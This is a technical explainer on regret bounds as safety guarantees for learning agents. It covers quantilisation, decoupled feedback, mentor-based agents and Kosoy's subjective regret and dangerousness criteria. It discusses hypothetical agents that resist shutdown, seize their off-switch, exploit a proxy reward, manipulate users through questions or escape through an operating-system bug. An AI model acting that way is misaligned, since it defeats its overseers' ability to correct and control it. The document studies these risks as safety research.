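The method also helps in the earlier example of ten risky states, where the proxy swaps the rewards of the best and the worst. A learner that maximises the proxy earns an intended reward of 0.1 per step. With q = 2 and n = 10, δ is 0.55, so a quantiliser picks from the five states with proxy rewards of 0.6 to 1. Their intended rewards are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.62.

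Random choice helps because the corrupt states are often the ones a maximiser would choose, as with the boat that circled in the lagoon. It would achieve nothing if corrupt states were scattered at random. Everitt and colleagues note that circling scored only about 20% more than winning the race, so a quantiliser could probably give up the extra score and choose among many ways to win.

Whether the learner randomises over actions or states also matters. Suppose one action leads to a good state with a proxy reward and an intended reward of 0.99, and 99 actions lead to a corrupt state with a proxy reward of 1 and an intended reward of 0. A learner that occasionally acts at random still ends up in the corrupt state nearly all the time. A quantiliser picks one of the two states at random, so it has an even chance of choosing the good one.

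When the learner can't earn reward by staying in one place, it has to randomise over policies. Many policies may collect their reward from the same corrupt state, so the general version chooses among policies that get their rewards from separate sets of states. Everitt and colleagues say this version is unsuitable for practical use. Its bound is also often weak, because a learner that must travel between rewards spends little time in any one rewarding state.

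In a test of the simple version of the quantiliser on a small grid, one corrupt tile had a proxy reward of 1 and an intended reward of 0, and one or more goal tiles were worth 0.9. With four goal tiles and δ = 0.8, the quantiliser averaged an intended reward of 0.77, compared with 0.01 for Q-learning, a standard algorithm. With one goal tile and the same δ, it averaged only 0.05. Lowering δ to 0.2 raised that to 0.38.

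Results also varied widely between runs, since each run commits to one tile. A low average shortfall may satisfy someone who runs thousands of copies, but a designer with a single deployment risks the agent settling permanently in a corrupt state.

### Getting feedback from elsewhere

With quantilisation, the loss is permanent because the learner never finds out which rewards are wrong. Decoupled feedback addresses this by giving the learner information about rewards in states other than its current one. The robot in the shower could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

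Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1. At most one state is corrupt, and a corrupt state can distort everything the learner observes while in it. Each pair in the table lists the rewards of states 1 and 2, in that order.

| Feedback | Observed from state 1 | Observed from state 2 | Possible intended rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, ?) | (?, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
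| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

With ordinary feedback, either observation could be false, so the learner can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both to be false. With decoupled feedback, the two reports agree, so any answer other than (0, 1) would mean that both states were corrupt.

If at most q states are corrupt, the learner can work out every intended reward if it can observe each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case, it takes a majority vote. If q is 2, five observing states are enough because at least three give the correct reward, whereas four could produce a tie.

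Once the learner knows the intended rewards, it can run a standard algorithm. Everitt and colleagues prove that the Bayesian learner has sublinear regret under these conditions, although it could do almost as badly as possible with ordinary feedback. The comparator is the best policy of any kind under the intended reward.

However, the learner has to be able to get from any state to any other, and finding the rewards may take a long time. The proof gives an upper bound of 4 × D × A^(2D) × S³ on the expected number of steps, where D is the diameter, A is the number of actions and S is the number of states. With 10 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 5, the bound is about 21 billion steps, although a sensible exploration strategy should need far fewer.

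The assumption about where errors come from matters more. It suits a faulty sensor that fails only in certain states, but not a judge who makes the same mistake in every state. If users overrate an assistant's confident guesses, collecting ratings from five users or from five different states will only confirm the error.

Sources of feedback also differ in how well they meet the condition. People can give careful evaluations in a laboratory where the designers have checked the sensors, and stories about good and bad behaviour can describe almost any situation from almost anywhere. But a learner that infers the reward by watching a person act learns mostly about states within easy reach. Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which such a learner misreads the person's actions in one state and prefers that state forever.

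### Golden Handcuffs

Both quantilisation and decoupled feedback have the learner explore every state, which is unacceptable if some states are irreversible. A mentor can show the learner what is worth doing, so it doesn't have to try everything itself.

Ebtekar and Cohen call their agent Golden Handcuffs. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also includes environments with rewards as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. At each step t, it chooses an action as follows:

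1. If it is partway through a stretch under a mentor's control, the mentor continues.
2. Otherwise, it calculates the highest average discounted reward it can expect from here. If this is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the action.
3. With probability t^(−1/3), it instead picks a mentor at random and hands over control for a stretch that grows in proportion to log t.
4. If no mentor is in control, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

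With L = 1,000, a 0.2% chance of getting −1,000 forever is enough to trigger the second step, even if the agent would otherwise get 1 forever. The third step gives the agent a chance to learn from the mentors when it is confident.

Ebtekar and Cohen measure regret against the best mentor by counting the steps at which some mentor would do better than the agent by at least ε if it took over from there. For any ε above zero, this count grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε), provided the agent doesn't pick the mentor too rarely. Because the mentor starts from the agent's current situation, an agent that had already ruined everything could have low regret, so safety requires a separate theorem.

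That theorem concerns events that a short computer program can recognise. If the shortest such program has K bits and L is at least 2^(K+c), for some constant c, the agent's own optimisation never triggers the event before a mentor does. The proof works because the prior is broad enough to include environments that behave normally until the event occurs and then give a reward of −L forever. No earlier observation can rule these environments out, and the prior gives them substantial weight when the event is simple. The agent therefore expects such a low reward after the event that it avoids causing it.

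This protects against ways of exploiting the proxy that are simple to describe and that no mentor would use, even if nobody has thought of them. It offers less protection against familiar behaviour. If a mentor occasionally guesses when it doesn't know an answer, the theorem doesn't rule out the agent guessing more often. A larger L could cover a more complex event, such as guessing on more than 90% of the last 1,000 questions.

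But each extra bit of complexity doubles the L required, and one term in the capability bound is 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). With L = 1,000, this term alone exceeds the largest possible total until T reaches about 2 × 10^20. The mentors may also have to control the agent much of the time. Under the theorem's schedule, with a discount factor of 0.99, they control it about 70% of the time after a million steps and 26% after a billion. With a discount factor of 0.9, the figures are 19% and 3%.

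The guarantees assume that the prior includes the true environment and that the mentors are safe even when they take over a situation that another policy created. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that their agent isn't computable. The agent might also build a successor that lacks its restraint, and a mentor might then be unable to stop that successor.

### Asking for help without seeing rewards

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) use a more demanding comparison in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They run the mentor separately from the same starting state and compare its total reward with the learner's. If the learner enters an irreversible state that the mentor would have avoided, every later loss counts as regret.

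Their learner never sees a reward. It learns only by asking the mentor what they would do, so there is no proxy to exploit, and the regret bound applies directly to the intended reward. At each step, the learner predicts the mentor's action. If it has seen the mentor take that action in a sufficiently similar state, it takes that action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and follows the recommendation. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions.

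The theorem depends on local generalization, which means that an action the mentor chose in one state, if taken in a similar state, has nearly the same consequences as the mentor's choice there. The learner also needs an accurate measure of similarity and a known policy class that contains the mentor's policy.

If n numbers describe each state, both the regret and the number of questions are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithms and constants. With n = 1 and a million steps, each is about 32,000, or 0.03 per step. With n = 10, each is about 530,000, so the learner might still be asking for help at half of all steps, and reducing the rate to 0.1 per step would take 10^22 steps. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as only barely sublinear when n is large and suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could improve them.

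### Does a modest comparator limit performance?

One objection to comparing a learner with a reference policy or a mentor is that the learner may never do much better than either. If the best available doctors cure 60% of patients, a learner guaranteed only to match them may still leave 40% of patients uncured.

The learner may do better than the guarantee, however. In the insulin experiments, training on the intended reward improved on the reference policy, and the learner with the chi-squared penalty achieved 86% of that improvement. Golden Handcuffs can also outperform its mentors, because it chooses most of its own actions in the long run. But Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that it will avoid any outcome that no mentor can achieve, even a good one, because it can't distinguish good new outcomes from bad ones.

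Kosoy (2019) proves in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that a learner can approach the optimal policy with help from an advisor that follows a worse one. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and in each state it must take the optimal action with probability greater than some small ε.

The learner starts with N hypotheses about how the environment works and how the mentor behaves. It repeatedly picks one at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while. It takes each action only if the mentor might take it under every hypothesis the learner still considers plausible, which makes the action safe. Otherwise, it lets the mentor act and learns from the result.

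Suppose only one of ten harmless actions earns a reward, and the mentor chooses among them at random. A learner that always defers to the mentor gets a tenth of the possible reward, while Kosoy's learner eventually gets nearly all of it. For an effective horizon of H steps, Kosoy's learner has total regret of order H^(3/4) against the optimal policy and defers on the order of H^(1/4) times.

These rates omit large constants. With ten hypotheses, ten actions and ε = 0.01, the regret bound is useful only for horizons of at least 250 million steps, even ignoring an unspecified constant. The theorem also assumes that the learner has the correct reward function. If the reward is wrong, a learner that is free to do better than the mentor is also free to exploit the error.

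A limit on performance may also be worth accepting. In the insulin experiments, training on the intended reward gained about 29,000 over the reference policy, whereas training on the proxy without a penalty lost about 526,000. If these were the only two possible outcomes, a designer would need to be 95% sure of the proxy before abandoning the reference policy for unrestricted optimisation. The threshold is 98% for traffic and 64% for the pandemic. However, caution can also sacrifice much of the possible improvement, and in the pandemic simulation the penalized learner achieved only 11% of it.

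The table compares the guarantees. "Optimal policy" means the best policy of any kind under the intended reward, except in the last row, where the theorem assumes that the given reward is correct.

| Method | Comparator | Reward the learner uses | Main assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared penalty, including the robust version | Reference policy | Proxy minus a penalty | The proxy has a known correlation with the intended reward on the reference policy's behaviour | Avoids good behaviour that the reference policy rarely shows |
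| Quantilisation | Optimal policy | Proxy, as a threshold | Good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones | A loss that more training doesn't remove |
| Decoupled feedback | Optimal policy | Intended reward, worked out from several observations | Every state has a safe observer or more than 2q observers | Extra feedback and exploration of every state |
| Golden Handcuffs | Best mentor, from the agent's current situation | Proxy, with a prior that allows −L | The prior includes the true environment, and the mentors are safe | Not computable, and avoids harmless novelty |
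| Asking for help, Plaut and colleagues | Mentor, from the same starting state | None | The mentor's actions carry over to similar states | Very slow when states have many features |
| Delegation, Kosoy | Optimal policy | Given reward | The mentor is always safe and sometimes optimal | Very long horizons, and no protection from a wrong reward |

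## Judging a regret bound offered as a safety guarantee

Kosoy's work on delegation is part of a larger programme that uses regret bounds as a formal account of alignment, where an aligned AI system is one that reliably pursues what its user wants. She argues that a proof of low regret is to some extent a proof of alignment if the reward in the theorem is the user's own and the comparator is strong. She wants a proof because developers may get only one chance with a very powerful system, and without a theory they can't tell whether results from weaker systems will carry over.

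### Ruling out bad behaviour indirectly

Byrnes (2021), in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, explains how such a bound would work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off. An agent that instead seized control of its off-switch would do badly on the reward its user cares about, so a bound that guarantees a high reward would rule this out, even if neither the theorem nor its proof mentions off-switches.

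Suppose an agent runs for a million steps, and halfway through its user notices a fault and tries to switch it off for good. If the agent complies, the user manages without it and the intended reward is 0.9 per step from then on. If it resists, the intended reward is 0.4 per step. Resisting loses 0.5 per step for 500,000 steps, which is far more than a regret bound of 1,000 allows. But this depends on how the theorem scores the two policies:

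| What the theorem counts after the halfway point | Complying, per step | Resisting, per step | Regret from resisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reward, each policy on its own history | 0.9 | 0.4 | 250,000 |
| Intended reward, both on the history where the agent resisted | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| A proxy reward that the agent can set to 1 once it has resisted | 0.9 | 1 | −50,000 |
| Intended reward, but only while the agent is running | 0 | 0.4 | −200,000 |

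The argument works only in the first row. Kosoy deals with the problem in the last row by treating the agent's destruction as a move into a state it can't leave, and giving that state the value of the world carrying on without the agent. The comparator class must also include a policy that complies, because if every policy in the class resisted, resisting would again produce no regret.

### A bound based on the user's beliefs

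Nobody can write down the user's reward in full, so Kosoy's subjective regret bound requires the agent to learn it, along with the user's beliefs about the world. As the agent's planning horizon grows, its expected reward, calculated with the user's rewards and probabilities, must approach that of the best possible policy.

In her proposal, the agent learns these by asking the user questions. It writes each question in a formal language and adds an explanation in ordinary language. The user can answer, decline to answer, reject the explanation, or change the answer later. Because some questions could manipulate the user, the agent uses quantilisation to choose what to ask, on the assumption that useful questions are much easier to find than manipulative ones.

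Kosoy lets the user's beliefs refer to computations that the user can't carry out, which makes this comparator stronger than the user's limited knowledge might suggest. For example, a doctor may believe that the best drug is whichever one a certain simulation would pick, but be unable to run the simulation. An agent that can run it could then treat patients better than the doctor would alone. But if the doctor is wrong to trust the simulation, the agent can follow it and still have no subjective regret.

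People also change their minds in ways that no consistent set of beliefs would explain. To allow for this, Kosoy adds up the loss from each action, judged by the user's beliefs and values when the agent takes it. Her definition distinguishes learning more about what one values from a change in those values. The best policy encourages the learning and avoids the change, so an agent can't reduce its regret by persuading its user to want something easier.

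Kosoy herself raised the serious objection that this bound assumes realizability, meaning here that the agent's prior allows an accurate model of the user's beliefs. If those beliefs are too complex for the prior, the bound guarantees nothing. Making an agent less capable could therefore make it more dangerous, because it may still understand the world well enough to cause a catastrophe but no longer understand its user well enough to know that it shouldn't.

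### Dangerousness

Kosoy's second criterion, dangerousness, is meant to hold even when the agent can't model its user. It uses a reference policy, such as doing nothing or imitating a person, and some event S that the agent can observe. It compares two policies:

- The first follows the reference policy until S happens, then switches to the best policy according to the user's beliefs and values.
- The second follows the agent's learning algorithm until S happens, then makes the same switch.

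The agent's dangerousness is the expected reward of the first policy minus that of the second. If it is zero or negative, running the agent until S leaves the user no worse off than the reference policy would. Kosoy wants an upper bound on dangerousness for every S, in every world that meets basic assumptions, for example that the reference policy is fairly safe and the user's beliefs don't change too fast.

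The switch at S is meant to detect an agent that does well now but destroys later opportunities. Suppose a better AI system arrives at S, after 100 days, and another 1,000 days follow. The reference policy earns 1 per day. The agent earns 2 per day by using up a resource that the better system would need. After S, the best policy earns 10 per day with the resource and 4 without it.

| | First 100 days | Next 1,000 days | Total |
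|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, then best policy | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 |
| Agent, then best policy | 200 | 4,000 | 4,200 |

The agent's dangerousness is 5,900. Without the switch, the agent would earn 2,200 over the whole period and the reference policy would earn 1,100, so the agent would look like an improvement.

The criterion also applies to shutdown. Suppose the reference policy complies when the user tries to switch the agent off, and the user's stated beliefs favour the shutdown. An agent that did something irreversible to stop the user would be very dangerous by this definition, because the loss would be permanent. An agent that resisted shutdown for a long time would also lose a lot of reward. An agent with low dangerousness can therefore delay shutdown only briefly and harmlessly.

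Kosoy thinks the criterion is achievable because an agent can check its predictions about the user without assuming anything about how the user thinks. If it correctly predicts the answers to 3,000 randomly chosen questions, it can be 95% confident that it would be wrong on fewer than 0.1% of such questions. It can then take only the actions that its checked predictions show to be safe, and otherwise follow the reference policy. The agent could attach a formal certificate to each action for an ordinary program to verify, so proving low dangerousness wouldn't require understanding how the agent comes up with its actions.

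She also gives a reason the criterion may be infeasible. The user may not be able to judge a complicated question without hearing arguments on both sides. The agent could then be sure of the user's first answer but not that the user would stick to it after hearing a rebuttal, because the agent can't test every possible rebuttal. She concedes that if her scheme needs such debates, a bound on dangerousness seems unattainable.

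Even without debates, an error rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 wrong predictions per million questions. An agent that searches for actions with favorable predictions is more likely to find those errors than a random sample, just as a learner finds the errors in a proxy.

Kosoy presented the question-and-answer scheme as preliminary, and her plans have since changed. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) describes a different hypothesised protocol, Physicalist Superimitation, for learning and acting on a user's values.

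### Byrnes's doubts and the replies

Byrnes finds the indirect argument suspiciously easy. When he considers a specific algorithm, making a capable agent provably corrigible looks very hard, yet here corrigibility follows from a general theorem about reward.

He examines a related 2021 proposal by Kosoy, which requires that an AI system not make things worse, in the user's view, than leaving the user to work alone. The user and the system share a keyboard, and the user regularly estimates how likely their project is to succeed or fail, and how soon. The system might sample five courses of action that the user could plausibly take over the next hour, then carry out the one it predicts the user will be most optimistic about afterwards. If the user alone has at most a 1% chance of causing a disaster in that hour, the system's choice has at most about a 5% chance of causing one. The system takes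 over only if the expected benefit outweighs the added risk.

Byrnes accepts that this would be safe if the system's predictions were accurate and it could act only through the keyboard. But to predict the consequences of an idea a researcher is about to write down, the system must first come up with the idea itself. He thinks this requires a system that searches for productive thoughts, sets itself subgoals and learns which kinds of thinking work. Such a system might work out that controlling its off-switch would help it keep thinking. It would then be dangerous while it was still learning to predict, before any bound on its prediction errors could help.

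He also argues that if a failure lowers the reward and only a particular design feature prevents it, the regret bound is false for systems without that feature. Any correct proof must therefore rely on the feature and deal with the failure explicitly.

Kosoy answers with a comparison to cryptography. A proof that a protocol is secure covers all attacks within the model's assumptions without listing them, and it takes a lot of hard work to reach. She still uses known failures to check whether a model's assumptions simply exclude the problem. In her framework, an agent that pursues the wrong goal corresponds to a malign hypothesis in the prior, roughly one that predicts well for a while and then misleads the agent. She agrees that capable systems will need to learn how to think, and says she is trying to formalise this.

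Byrnes and Kosoy also disagree about what the theory covers. Byrnes thinks it suits simple algorithms that update probabilities over a list of hypotheses, and he doubts that such algorithms will ever match people at inventing concepts. Kosoy replies that low regret is a criterion for judging any algorithm. In the comments on Byrnes's post, she adds that deep reinforcement learning must also satisfy such bounds, although nobody can yet describe the right prior or say how fast regret falls.

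Kosoy is right about the logic, since a true bound excludes resistance even if the proof never mentions resistance. Byrnes doubts that anyone can prove such a bound for a highly capable system, and Kosoy's remark about deep learning suggests that nobody currently can. Another commenter pointed out that the shared-keyboard proposal still depends on people behaving well, for instance by giving well-calibrated estimates. Kosoy agreed, and described her method as starting with strong assumptions and then weakening them.

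As in cryptography, a valid proof can fail to guarantee safety in practice. Attackers have recovered secret keys by timing a computer's calculations, a method that many security proofs don't cover. Similarly, Kosoy's bounds cover only what the agent does through its intended output channel. They don't apply if the agent exploits a bug in the operating system and sends messages over the internet. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it, could prevent this in principle but is extremely slow.

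### Rare disasters

A regret bound can be correct, use the right reward, and still permit a disaster. This problem came up in an online discussion of the research agenda of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. One participant argued that mistakes in new conditions are usually manageable, because developers can retrain the system on the new data, and neural networks seem in practice to satisfy something like a regret bound. The problem is much harder when even a few errors are too many. A system might disable the mechanism meant to correct its failures, and then nobody could retrain it. The natural remedy is to also guarantee that the system never fails that badly, but another participant suspected that even a combination of guarantees would be insufficient.

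*Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that online training, in which a system keeps learning from new cases as they arrive, gives only an average-case regret bound, so individual errors can still occur.

Suppose a learner can lose at most 1 per round relative to the comparator. A regret bound of 1,000 over a million rounds then permits 1,000 complete failures, which can come at any time. The learner could match the comparator for 999,000 rounds and then fail in all of the last 1,000.

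If regret is bounded by √T after every T rounds, a learner with less regret so far can fail more times in the future without violating the bound. After a million rounds, a learner with zero regret could fail about 1,000 times in a row, while one whose regret had already reached 1,000 would have to match the comparator for the next 2,000 rounds before it could completely fail again. Developers might therefore try to provoke as many mistakes as possible during training, so that the bound permits fewer later. Christiano considers this extremely infeasible, because developers would need to know the exact bound and find every mistake the system could make.

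He suggests using the bound where failures are harmless. For example, one AI system could repeatedly search for inputs that make another misbehave. If the bound allows the searcher 1,000 complete failures, at least one of 1,001 searches must not fail completely. A failed search wastes some time but doesn't hurt anyone. This works only if the comparator class contains a policy that is good at finding such inputs.

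Another approach is to make the reward reflect how bad a disaster is. If the regret bound is 1,000 and each disaster lowers the total reward by more than 1,000, the bound rules out even one, provided the comparator avoids disasters and the learner can't make up the loss elsewhere. But standard bounds grow in proportion to the range of rewards. Raising the penalty for a disaster from 1 to 10,000 also raises the bound from 1,000 to 10 million, which still permits 1,000 disasters. A higher penalty helps only if the learner has a way to avoid disasters without trying them, such as a mentor's advice.

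If a theorem scores each policy on its own history, regret can include the large loss from entering an irreversible state. Suppose entering such a state adds 0.5 to regret at each step from then on. Entering it at the start of a million steps would add 500,000, and a regret bound of 1,000 would allow it only in the last 2,000 steps. But if the bound holds only in expectation, it allows a 0.2% chance of entering the state at the start. Losses after the millionth step don't count. Kosoy's event S addresses the same kind of omission, because it includes what a better policy could still have achieved later.

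Several of AISI's open problems concern this gap between average and worst-case performance. One is whether a system could apply online training methods to candidate actions before carrying any of them out. Another is whether it could decline to act when unsure while keeping overall regret bounded. Declining reduces the immediate risk but also removes the hardest cases from the data the system learns from.

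### Five questions to ask in order

The first three questions below establish what the regret figure measures. The fourth checks whether the theorem applies to the system being judged, and the fifth translates the figure into possible harm.

1. **Which class?** Identify the comparator class and estimate how good its best policy is.
2. **Which reward?** Check whether the theorem uses the intended reward or a proxy. For a proxy, look for separate limits on how much it underrates the comparator and overrates the learner, since a regret bound supplies only one of the terms in the four-term inequality.
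3. **Whose history?** Check whether each comparator is scored on the history it would have produced or on the learner's. In the second case, a learner can ruin its own future without regret.
4. **Which assumptions?** List everything the proof requires, such as realizability, reversible mistakes or a safe mentor, and look for evidence of each one in the actual system. Check also that the theorem covers the algorithm that developers will run.
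5. **What does the bound permit in the worst case?** Put in the real horizon and constants, then divide the result by the cost of the worst failure. Check whether the bound holds in expectation or with high probability, and what happens after the horizon.

Applied to Kosoy's subjective bound, the questions have these answers:

| Question | Kosoy's subjective regret bound |
|---|---|
| Which class? | All policies. The comparator is the best one by the user's beliefs, so it can still be poor if those beliefs are wrong. |
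| Which reward? | The user's own values, which the agent infers from answers. Manipulated or misunderstood answers would turn this into a proxy. |
| Whose history? | The comparator's own, if the user's beliefs are consistent. Otherwise each action is scored when the agent takes it, so an irreversible mistake counts only if the user's beliefs at that moment recognise the harm. |
| Which assumptions? | The agent's prior can model the user's beliefs accurately, manipulative questions are hard to find, and the agent acts only through its intended channel. |
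| What does it permit? | The criterion gives no rate, so it sets no limit at any particular horizon. An agent within 1% of the best expected reward could have a 1% chance of losing everything. |

A theorem that met this criterion would support the claim that, over a long enough horizon, an agent that can accurately model its user's beliefs will do nearly as well as any policy could, as judged by that user's beliefs and values. It would not support the claim that the agent is safe to run in the short term, or that a weaker version is safe at all. For those claims, developers would also need a numerical bound on dangerousness, with a reference policy they already trust.
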